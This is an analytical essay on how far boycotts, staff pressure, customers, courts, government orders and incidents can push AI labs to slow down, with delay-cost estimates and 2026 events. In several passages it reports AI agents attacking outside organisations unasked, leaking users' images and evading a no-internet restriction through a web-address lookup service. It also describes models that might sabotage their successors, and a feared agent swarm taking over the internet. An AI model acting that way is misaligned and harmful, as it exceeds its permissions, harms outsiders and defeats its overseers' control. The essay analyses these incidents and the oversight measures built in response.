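The estimated loss from a month's delay is the weakest part of the calculation. At the middle stake, winning back 1.5 million subscribers would justify a delay of about a week, but this becomes a month if the monthly loss is 0.57% and three or four days if it is 5.25%. A lab might wait more than five weeks to win those subscribers back if it expects a shared market and a small loss from delay, but it would wait half a day if it expects a winner-take-all race and a large loss.

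A boycott of ChatGPT could grow as large as the one against Bud Light, since changing chatbots is easy and Claude's sudden popularity suggests that many people know it. But MediaPost's commentary argued that consumer boycotts seldom work even when people understand what they are buying and have an alternative, and that most people who use AI have neither that understanding nor an alternative. The businesses that now supply half of OpenAI's revenue are also not much like beer drinkers or car buyers. A company that has built its software around one lab's models will not switch as casually as someone choosing a beer.

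The effect of a boycott also depends on where the customers go. If they all move to other AI labs, as Tesla's buyers moved to other carmakers, the industry loses nothing. The boycott weakens OpenAI's position in the race and gives its competitors more money for computing power. QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini, which are made by two other frontier labs, along with some smaller services that it considered more private.

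### Two ways to get the sum wrong

Comparing a month's lost revenue with a lab's total value makes a boycott look too small. The 1.5 million subscribers would pay $30 million a month, which is 0.0024% of $1.25 trillion. This understates the boycott's effect by a factor of about 300, because the valuation includes all the money investors expect in future and the $30 million covers only one month. Comparing lost value with monthly revenue is equally misleading, because it makes the loss look too large. A $9 billion loss in value is more than two months of OpenAI's revenue, but only about 0.7% of the $1.25 trillion valuation.

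The multiple of 25 applies only to a lasting loss. If the same subscribers left for three months and then returned, OpenAI would lose $90 million, about as much as an hour and a half of delay would cost it at the middle stake. Most political shopping seems closer to this temporary loss. Goya's extra sales lasted less than three weeks, while Bud Light's losses lasted longer, partly because shops had rearranged their shelves. Campaigners can therefore judge a boycott's worth better by how many people are still away after six months than by how many left in the first weekend.

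When someone stops using the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI saves the cost of answering them, so the direct effect may even be a small gain. Any harm comes through investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that OpenAI is still far from profitable. It therefore needs investors to believe that its audience will keep growing, and a boycott that weakened that belief could cost it more than the lost subscriptions. But investors who were ready to pay $1.25 trillion in November don't seem to have lost much confidence.

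The other mistake is to count losses that the lab can't recover by conceding, which the concession test leaves out. For a boycott:

*P = customers' total value × share of them who would stay or return only if the lab conceded*

In some conflicts, a concession can stop nearly all the damage. A Woolworth's manager said the 1960 sit-ins against segregation in Greensboro, North Carolina, had cost the store some $200,000 and halved its profits for the year. The protesters were there because the store would not serve Black customers at its lunch counter. Once it agreed to serve them, the protesters had no reason to continue, so the concession could prevent almost all further losses.

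OpenAI had much less to gain by conceding. QuitGPT's count rose from 1.5 million to 2.5 million and then to four million after the company had amended the contract. By then the campaign had many other complaints, including Brockman's donations, the company's data centres and its turn away from being a nonprofit. Changing one clause could not end the boycott, and even cancelling the whole Pentagon deal might not have. Some customers had also settled into using other chatbots. Claude had recently begun letting users import what another chatbot remembered about them, so people who switched could keep some of their history and had less reason to come back.

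Suppose a quarter of the 1.5 million subscribers would have returned if OpenAI had met a particular demand. *P* then falls from $9 billion to $2.25 billion, which is worth less than two days at the middle stake. The other $6.75 billion might satisfy people who want to punish the company, but OpenAI loses it either way, so it gives OpenAI no reason to comply.

The rule can also add customers who haven't left yet to *P*. If OpenAI feared on 2 March that another five million subscribers would cancel unless it did something, their $30 billion belonged in *P* even though they were all still paying. A campaign may therefore put the most pressure on a company in its first few days, when the company doesn't know how far it will spread. Three months later, the company can check its accounts to see how much it lost. The 295% rise in uninstalls was a poor measure of how many people had left, but it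 may have frightened managers who had no better information.

### What a boycott of this size can buy

A boycott like QuitGPT's can win changes that take no research time and don't anger anyone more important to the lab than its lost customers. The surveillance clause and the end of Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are both changes of this kind. A boycott should also be able to get a lab to drop gag clauses from employment contracts and publish finished safety tests. Even a few hundred million dollars of avoidable loss is probably enough to win such changes, and a lab may concede just to stop the headlines.

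Outside testing is near the limit of what a boycott of this size could win. If it runs alongside the lab's own tests, it might delay a release by only a week. At the middle stake, a week of lost position costs the lab about as much as permanently losing the claimed 1.5 million subscribers. Releasing a week late costs less than that as long as research continues, so agreeing to the testing may be worthwhile even if it would bring back only some of those customers. If the testers have to wait until the lab finishes its own tests and the delay grows to four weeks, the boycott is probably too small.

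The pressure from a consumer boycott is far too small to make a lab withhold a finished model for months or slow its research while rivals carry on. At the middle stake, a six-month pause costs about $250 billion. To threaten that much, a boycott would have to take away 40% of OpenAI's consumer revenue for good, a loss comparable to Tesla's, and the company would have to believe that every one of those customers would return if it paused. At the high stake, the same pause costs $1.65 trillion, more than investors think all of OpenAI is worth. No consumer boycott could match that, even before counting anything the company's leaders would give up to keep a rival from winning.

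Campaigners also could not get the weapons clause changed, although changing it would not have slowed OpenAI's research. Anthropic had lost its federal customers over a similar refusal, and OpenAI had reason to fear the same. To succeed, campaigners would have had to threaten OpenAI with a larger loss than the government could, or persuade the government to want something different.

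## Check the estimate against September 2026

In September 2026 the frontier labs came under much heavier pressure than any boycott had created. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, members of Congress wanted to act on AI before the midterm elections, and OpenAI's reputation was still suffering from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If the estimates are roughly right, the labs should have quickly agreed to anything that took no research time, but agreed to slow down only if their rivals did too. The labs mostly behaved this way, although Anthropic later gave up more on its own than the estimates suggest.

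### From a staff letter to a White House accord

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development later, rather than a slowdown now, and Axios noted their view that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Leaders at some of the labs also supported the letter. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, as did three of Anthropic's co-founders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

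OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Because of the words "for much longer", his warning did not rule out releasing Astra.

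On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within days legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session and do something about AI.

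Four lab leaders then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

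Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Amodei's plans. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down anyway, without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Earlier, on the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

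President Trump also opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his pushback among the obstacles, along with competition and the profit motive, and describes a White House that doesn't want to lose its edge over China. According to Parekh, Washington called the idea a hoax.

On 29 September Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign something he could support. The heads of Nvidia and five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that he called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promised four layers of control:

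- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

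Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished. Huang signed the accord two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, so it probably didn't include one. OpenAI launched several products the same day, including a new personal assistant.

### What the labs promised and what they did

The September promises fall into three groups, and the labs treated each differently.

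| | Promised in September | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Four lab leaders endorse a slower pace | Complete the same day |
| **Access and audits** | Anthropic and OpenAI promise evaluators employee-like access; all the accord's signatories promise an outside auditor | Anthropic gives a METR team broad access; OpenAI gives four groups narrower access |
| **Speed** | Left to agreements among labs and governments | Anthropic delays a training run and pauses releases |

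Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its own staff. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and from the start this was its only unconditional offer. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which he thought would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step was an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that the democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

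This kind of access is valuable. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model might also sabotage its successor while only the lab's staff were using it. And testers who see only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, wanted to do this work itself. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, rather like bank supervisors who sit among a bank's employees.

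None of this has to delay a model, but it can expose a lab's secrets, and both companies kept some control over those. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

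OpenAI took a month longer and offered less. Altman had called employee-like access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same without waiting for a law. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, but only within limits that the two sides agree on.

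Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen well and deserved some credit, since nobody forced it to. He also thought it had fallen short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a weaker standard, and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which would at least show readers where the gaps are.

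Whether Google, Meta and xAI have appointed the outside auditors they promised in the accord is less clear.

Anthropic eventually slowed down. It held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), in addition to the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait described earlier. Parekh reports that the release pause will last until the company has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Parekh also reports that Amodei called his voluntary steps experiments. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

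It is harder to know whether any other lab has slowed down since September, because labs keep their training schedules secret. (OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but that was in the summer.) The public models don't show a slowdown. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills needed for AI research were still improving fast. But models on sale in November may well have begun training before September, so a slowdown that began in September might not show up in such tests until 2027.

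### Why the labs moved together

The timing points to public and political pressure. Amodei published four days after Coxon resigned and less than eight weeks before the midterms. Data centres were unpopular at the time, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

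But the labs had adopted most of this position before the public noticed. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, and the staff letter came out in July. Public attention in September explains why four rivals spoke on the same day better than it explains what they said.

Pressure from staff is harder to separate from the views of managers, since so many managers signed the letter. Employees do influence the labs, and Amodei (2026) describes one way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that candidates might name whatever they thought Anthropic wanted to hear, which would mislead its rivals about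 what recruits care about. This influence works through hiring, and a competitor can copy a practice such as letting in evaluators more easily than a six-month delay.

Amodei himself gave frightening incidents as the explanation. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster progress, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

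Unlike a boycott, an incident changes the concession test by raising a leader's own estimate of the danger. A month of extra safety work becomes more valuable, so the leader loses less on net by complying, while the loss from holding out may not change. If that happened in 2026, campaigners can't count on the same result in a year without an incident, however many people they organise.

The cynical explanation is that the labs wanted to write their own rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. The weak bill that Anthropic was circulating in October fits his warning. Anthropic's proposals at the end of November fit it less well, because Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block training and opposed letting companies escape liability merely by complying with the law.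 Sacks's own test was whether a lab would slow down before the government made it, and Anthropic has now passed that test in a small way.

A slowdown might also suit the leading lab. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to sell its shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but objected to the industry regulating itself. The advantage he describes is real, because the leader keeps its position if every lab slows down but loses it by slowing down alone.

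On this theory, the labs that were behind should have objected to a slowdown, but Musk agreed. His agreement is weak evidence against the theory because his three words on social media didn't commit xAI to anything. A lab that is behind can welcome a slowdown, wait for the leaders to slow down, and then catch up.

These explanations overlap too much to say how much each contributed. Most plausibly, the incidents and the faster progress changed what some leaders believed, and the politics of September determined when they said so. Self-interest probably had more influence on the form of the promises, since the first ones were also the least demanding.

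### Does the accord make anyone slow down?

Gan argues that the accord does not slow the race, because it changes neither the prize for arriving early nor the small share of the danger that each lab takes into account. The labs in his model race exactly as fast as before. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

The audits could make labs safer at a given speed, but labs would give up part of that safety by going faster. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. Racing labs would then raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because going faster had become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on research, it would be 4%.

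Gan also considers audits that make safety research more productive. If labs learned twice as much from it each month, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 32% at the old speed. The labs would then speed up until it reached 44%, undoing more than a quarter of the reduction. That is still much better than 75%, so a lab's critics shouldn't dismiss audits just because labs keep racing.

The first of these calculations probably overstates how much labs would speed up. In it, labs spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. A real lab couldn't do that for long, especially with tens of billions of dollars in computing bills to pay. It happens in the model because Gan leaves customer revenue out of what the labs try to maximise, and he acknowledges that including it could change the result.

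A better objection is that inspection has to come before any limit on speed. No lab will accept a common rule if its rivals can secretly break it, and Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying a promise to slow down. Gan himself cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The accord could therefore make a later rule easier to enforce without slowing anybody now. It would help more if it required the companies to publish their auditors' results, because inspecting a lab does little to reassure rivals who never see what the auditors found.

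Audits might also change what the labs believe. Gan's model assumes that labs know how dangerous they are, but real labs have to guess. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait later that month, though the finding may not have caused it. If an evaluator persuaded a lab that the danger was greater than it had thought, the lab would have a reason of its own to slow down, even if its commercial gain from speed hadn't changed.

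Gan's conclusion is right about the accord as written. Whether it holds in the longer run depends on what the companies and Congress do with the information the auditors collect.

### How well the prediction did

The waiting period is the best test of the estimate because Amodei proposed two versions of it, one of 14 days for Anthropic alone and one of 60 to 90 days, required by law, for every frontier lab. The table shows the cost of each, using the middle stake of $1.5 trillion, a loss of 2.75% for each month that Anthropic falls behind, and Lifland's estimates of how much the waits would delay the automation of AI research.

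| Wait | Who waits | Delay | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic alone | Two weeks | $19 billion |
| 60 to 90 days | Anthropic alone | Two months | $83 billion |
| 60 to 90 days | Every competing lab | Two months | $7.5 billion |

By this estimate, the long wait under a common rule would cost Anthropic less than half as much as the short wait alone. As the concession test predicts, Anthropic adopted the short wait, asked for the common rule and declined to take the long wait alone. The estimated cost under the common rule is too low if Chinese labs, which an American law wouldn't bind, are close behind. The result also depends on the assumed cost of a month's wait. At 0.57%, the short wait alone would cost about $4 billion and the long wait alone about $17 billion, while the cost under the common rule would stay the same. The common rule would then cost more than the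 short wait, but still much less than the long wait alone.

Olle Häggström drew the same distinction and was appalled by it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14 days for each of six generations of models would give humanity 84 extra days at most. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop alone and tell everyone why. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to think otherwise. Their disagreement is about the race belief, and no plausible loss of customers would settle it.

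The other promises fit the prediction fairly well. Four labs made statements within a day, evaluators' access took weeks and came with restrictions, and no lab offered in September to slow down alone. The prediction would have failed if a lab had refused to let evaluators in, or had stopped training for six months while the others continued. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had said months earlier, when it rewrote its safety policy, that its most demanding promises would depend on what its competitors did.

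Anthropic's behaviour at the end of November fits the estimate worst. The estimated $19 billion cost of waiting is about twice the value of the 1.5 million subscribers that boycotters claimed to have taken from OpenAI, yet Anthropic accepted it without a matching promise from any rival. It also stopped releasing new frontier models, which reduces its sales immediately. Perhaps its leaders think the safety work is worth that much, or hope that going first will help to pass the law. They may also believe that a short delay costs far less than 2.75% a month, in which case the middle estimates in the earlier sections understate what pressure can achieve.

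Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $130 billion. The delay could still have cost shareholders $19 billion, because a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed when the share price moves so much in a morning. But a chief executive who feared that any slowdown would make the share price fall now has a counterexample.

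If Anthropic extends its training delay in January, it will give up more with every week that its rivals don't also delay. An extension of several months while OpenAI and Google kept training would be much stronger evidence against the prediction than anything a lab did in 2026.

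## Choose pressures that cost a lab time, or that bind its rivals too

When commenting on Harris's post, Johnston first thought that the race made it almost impossible for campaigners to threaten an AI lab with a large enough loss to sway it. Harris replied that the race could also help campaigners. If falling slightly behind hurts a lab so much, then the threat of even a few months' delay should worry it. Johnston soon agreed and became much less sure of the original view.

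The reply works best when the pressure itself takes time from the lab. Suppose a demand would delay a lab by *m* months. A campaign threatens to delay it by *d* months, and the lab would avoid a share *s* of that delay by conceding. Both sides of the concession test are then in months, so the price of a month cancels out:

*the lab concedes if s × d ≥ m*

A lab with a $10 trillion stake is then no harder to move than one with a $250 billion stake. The threat also works on a leader who holds the race belief, because it would lose the lead to a rival as surely by being disrupted for a month as by agreeing to wait for one. Agreeing may even be slightly better, since the lab can spend that month on safety work.

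Johnston extended the point to bad publicity, but this extension is less convincing. When the prize is bigger, a lab will accept less delay to avoid losing a given number of subscribers, so the threat of losing them is a weaker pressure. The race strengthens the pressure from bad publicity only if the publicity slows research, for example by driving away staff.

A threat of delay also has to be believable, and it has to stop when the lab gives in. Few lawful threats meet both conditions and are large enough. (Sabotage and intimidation would cost a lab time too, but they are crimes, they endanger people, and they would turn the lab's staff and the public against the campaign.)

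### Researchers who might leave

The clearest case of successful pressure came from a lab's own employees. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days.

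A demand to slow down would be much harder to organise. Most of the staff wanted Altman back, and many had shares whose value depended on the company surviving. A long pause would divide them and might make their shares worth less.

A smaller group could still matter. If departures cut a lab's research output by 10% for six months, until replacements settled in, the lab would lose about 18 days of progress. At the middle stake of $1.5 trillion and 2.75% a month, that delay would cost it $25 billion, almost three times the value of the subscribers QuitGPT claimed to have taken from OpenAI. The figure is too high if AI systems can take over much of the work, or if the people who leave had worked mainly on safety. If they join a rival, the industry may not slow down at all.

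Neither of 2026's main appeals to staff used this leverage. The employees who signed the July letter didn't threaten to leave, and Bengio called for people to quit without saying what a lab could do to keep them. A conditional pledge would be stronger because the lab would have something to gain by agreeing. For example, fifty researchers might promise to stop working on new capabilities, or resign, if their lab trained its next model without an outside inspection, and to stay if it allowed one.

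### Business customers and courts

Businesses supply roughly $25 billion of OpenAI's annualised revenue. If customers responsible for a tenth of that left for good, OpenAI would lose $2.5 billion a year, which would lower its valuation by $62.5 billion at 25 times revenue. At the middle stake, avoiding that loss would justify a delay of about six weeks.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, some of them governments, and leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Yet OpenAI's revenue kept growing fast while most of this came out, and so did Anthropic's after federal agencies banned its products. So far, businesses seem to care more about what a model can do for them than about incidents or bans like these.

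Customers may still win changes that protect them. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. A bank or hospital could refuse to renew its contract unless the lab promised to report such incidents within three days. Keeping that promise would take no research time, and the customer would have an obvious reason to insist on it.

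Harris also suggested targeting a company with more to lose outside AI. Microsoft might be more vulnerable than OpenAI to a boycott of its whole product range. The same reasoning applies to Google, which sells advertising and cloud services to many firms that have never bought an AI model from it.

Lawsuits have cost AI labs more money than consumer boycotts have, but they haven't delayed the labs much. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The authors wanted compensation for their books, and Anthropic kept training models. The settlement equals the loss from about one day of delay at the middle stake, or about nine days if the stake is Anthropic's valuation at the time, $183 billion.

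As Tan pointed out, liability for future accidents has the advantage that whoever deploys the dangerous system bears the cost. But the liability would have to be very large to slow a race on its own. Suppose a lab expected to pay $300 billion for damage done by an escaped swarm of agents. Losing a month costs the lab $41 billion at the middle stake, so liability would justify waiting a month only if that reduced the chance of such an accident by almost 14 percentage points. A lab also can't pay for damage that exceeds what the company is worth, so liability wouldn't give it a financial reason to weigh the full danger.

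Officials can sometimes ask for more than money. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business in 2025 and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose it. They agreed not to in October, after the company accepted conditions that included letting a safety committee under its nonprofit parent halt the release of a model. The pressure came when OpenAI needed permission for something valuable, and it ended when the company accepted the conditions. The agreement did not itself stop a release, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is unproven until someone has used it or an outsider has watched a test of it.

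### The order that took two models off sale

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). It restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

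No boycott has ever taken a lab's best models away from all its customers in a day. But the direct cost was probably modest. Anthropic was taking in roughly $130 million a day that quarter, so losing all its sales for 19 days would have cost it about $2.4 billion. At the middle stake, that is worth less than two days of delay. The real loss was smaller, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

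An order that stopped research would set a lab back far more. This order covered foreigners inside the United States, where many AI researchers are foreign citizens. If the government applied the same wording to a lab's internal work, the lab might have to keep some of its own staff away from its best models.

The order is a poor model for campaigners because it bound one lab and left its rivals free to take its customers. It is also unclear what Anthropic had to do to end it. The company called it an "export controls directive", but the government had not published the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. Officials could also use such a power to punish a company they disliked, and a judge later found that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic to punish it.

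Even so, the effect spread beyond one company. The same Lawfare analysis reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic objected to the method more than to the power. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

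### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI lost more research time to break-ins by its own agents than to any campaign. After revealing on 21 July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at that time.

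The new safeguards failed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a service for looking up web addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, and one of its staff wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (quoted by Kahn). The company said on 23 October that it had resumed training with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

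The two pauses lasted about six weeks in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the delay would have cost $57 billion at the middle stake. If they had stopped only 5 to 7% of it, as in Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's postponed training run, the delay would have cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. The actual cost was probably in between, because the pauses stopped experiments as well as a single training run. Outsiders can't narrow the range much. OpenAI would not tell reporters when the first slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

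A less visible change could delay a lab as much as either pause. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training towards safety. In Gan's model, a lab that permanently lowers its research share from 50% to 45% finishes the takeoff about 18 days later, and one that lowers it to 40% finishes about 39 days later. Demanding that labs commit a fixed share of computing power to safety might therefore achieve more than demanding a short, dramatic pause, though it is harder to check.

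OpenAI did all this without a promise from its rivals. Altman said the field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). This counts against the prediction that labs will slow down only together. Anthropic first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 1 September, it had paused some of its own work after break-ins by its models and had resumed most of that work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

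Campaigners can't easily repeat this, because an accident gives a lab its own reasons to stop, including the fear of a worse one. Political pressure may also have helped. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Sanders in August had influenced OpenAI, but there is no good way to separate the threat's effect from the accident's. Campaigners can still have a demand ready for the next accident. A lab that has already stopped training loses nothing more by agreeing to an inspection before it restarts, so a demand made on the first day could be unusually easy to grant.

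The table puts these pressures in the same units. It uses the middle stake of $1.5 trillion and a loss of 2.75% a month.

| Pressure | Value to the lab | Equivalent delay | Does conceding end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff departures cut research output by 10% for six months | $25 billion | 18 days | Only for staff who haven't left |
| A tenth of OpenAI's business revenue goes for good | $62.5 billion | 6 weeks | If customers ask for something specific |
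| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 1 day | Yes, but the authors wanted money |
| The June order against Anthropic | At most $2.4 billion | Under 2 days | Unclear, since the text is secret |
| OpenAI's two pauses | $3 billion to $57 billion | 2 days to 6 weeks | No campaign controlled them |

The two largest avoidable losses in the table are hypothetical. Delay is the right thing to threaten a lab with, but campaigners have few lawful ways to delay one by much. The alternative is to reduce what the lab would lose by complying with the demand.

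### What one lab's restraint achieves

Nick Moës, who runs the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while others didn't (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). He concluded that a pause has to cover the whole industry. Gan calculates how much difference that would make by comparing one lab that holds back with a rule that holds all three labs to the same research share. With neither restraint, the labs spend half their computing power on research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

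| Research share | What the two rivals do if one lab adopts it | Catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Catastrophe if all three must | One lab's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Slow to 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | Slow to 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | Slow to 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Restraint by one lab achieves only a small part of the gain, partly because a catastrophe at another lab would still ruin everyone. Measured by total hazard instead of the probability of catastrophe, a lab that nearly stops achieves about 41% of the gain, more than its own third, because its rivals slow down too. Restraint by one lab is therefore quite useful, though that lab gives up most of its chance of winning.

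Under the common rule, by contrast, each lab loses only about 3% of its stake to the delay when all of them are delayed by a year. That is slightly more than one lab would lose by arriving a month late on its own. An American law might not be able to impose a delay much longer than a year, because a foreign rival could catch up. If the delay is limited to 12 months, Gan's best common rule sets the research share at 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. That reduction is much smaller than an unlimited rule offers, but larger than any reduction one lab achieves alone in the table.

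Gan finds one other way to remove the advantage of speed. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in his model the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publication would also reach foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the results. Campaigners would be wise to ask for openness about safety research first.

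### When two firms can hold back without a law

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the pace set by the common rule fails because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This result depends partly on the assumption that each lab chooses its research share once and never reacts to what the others do.

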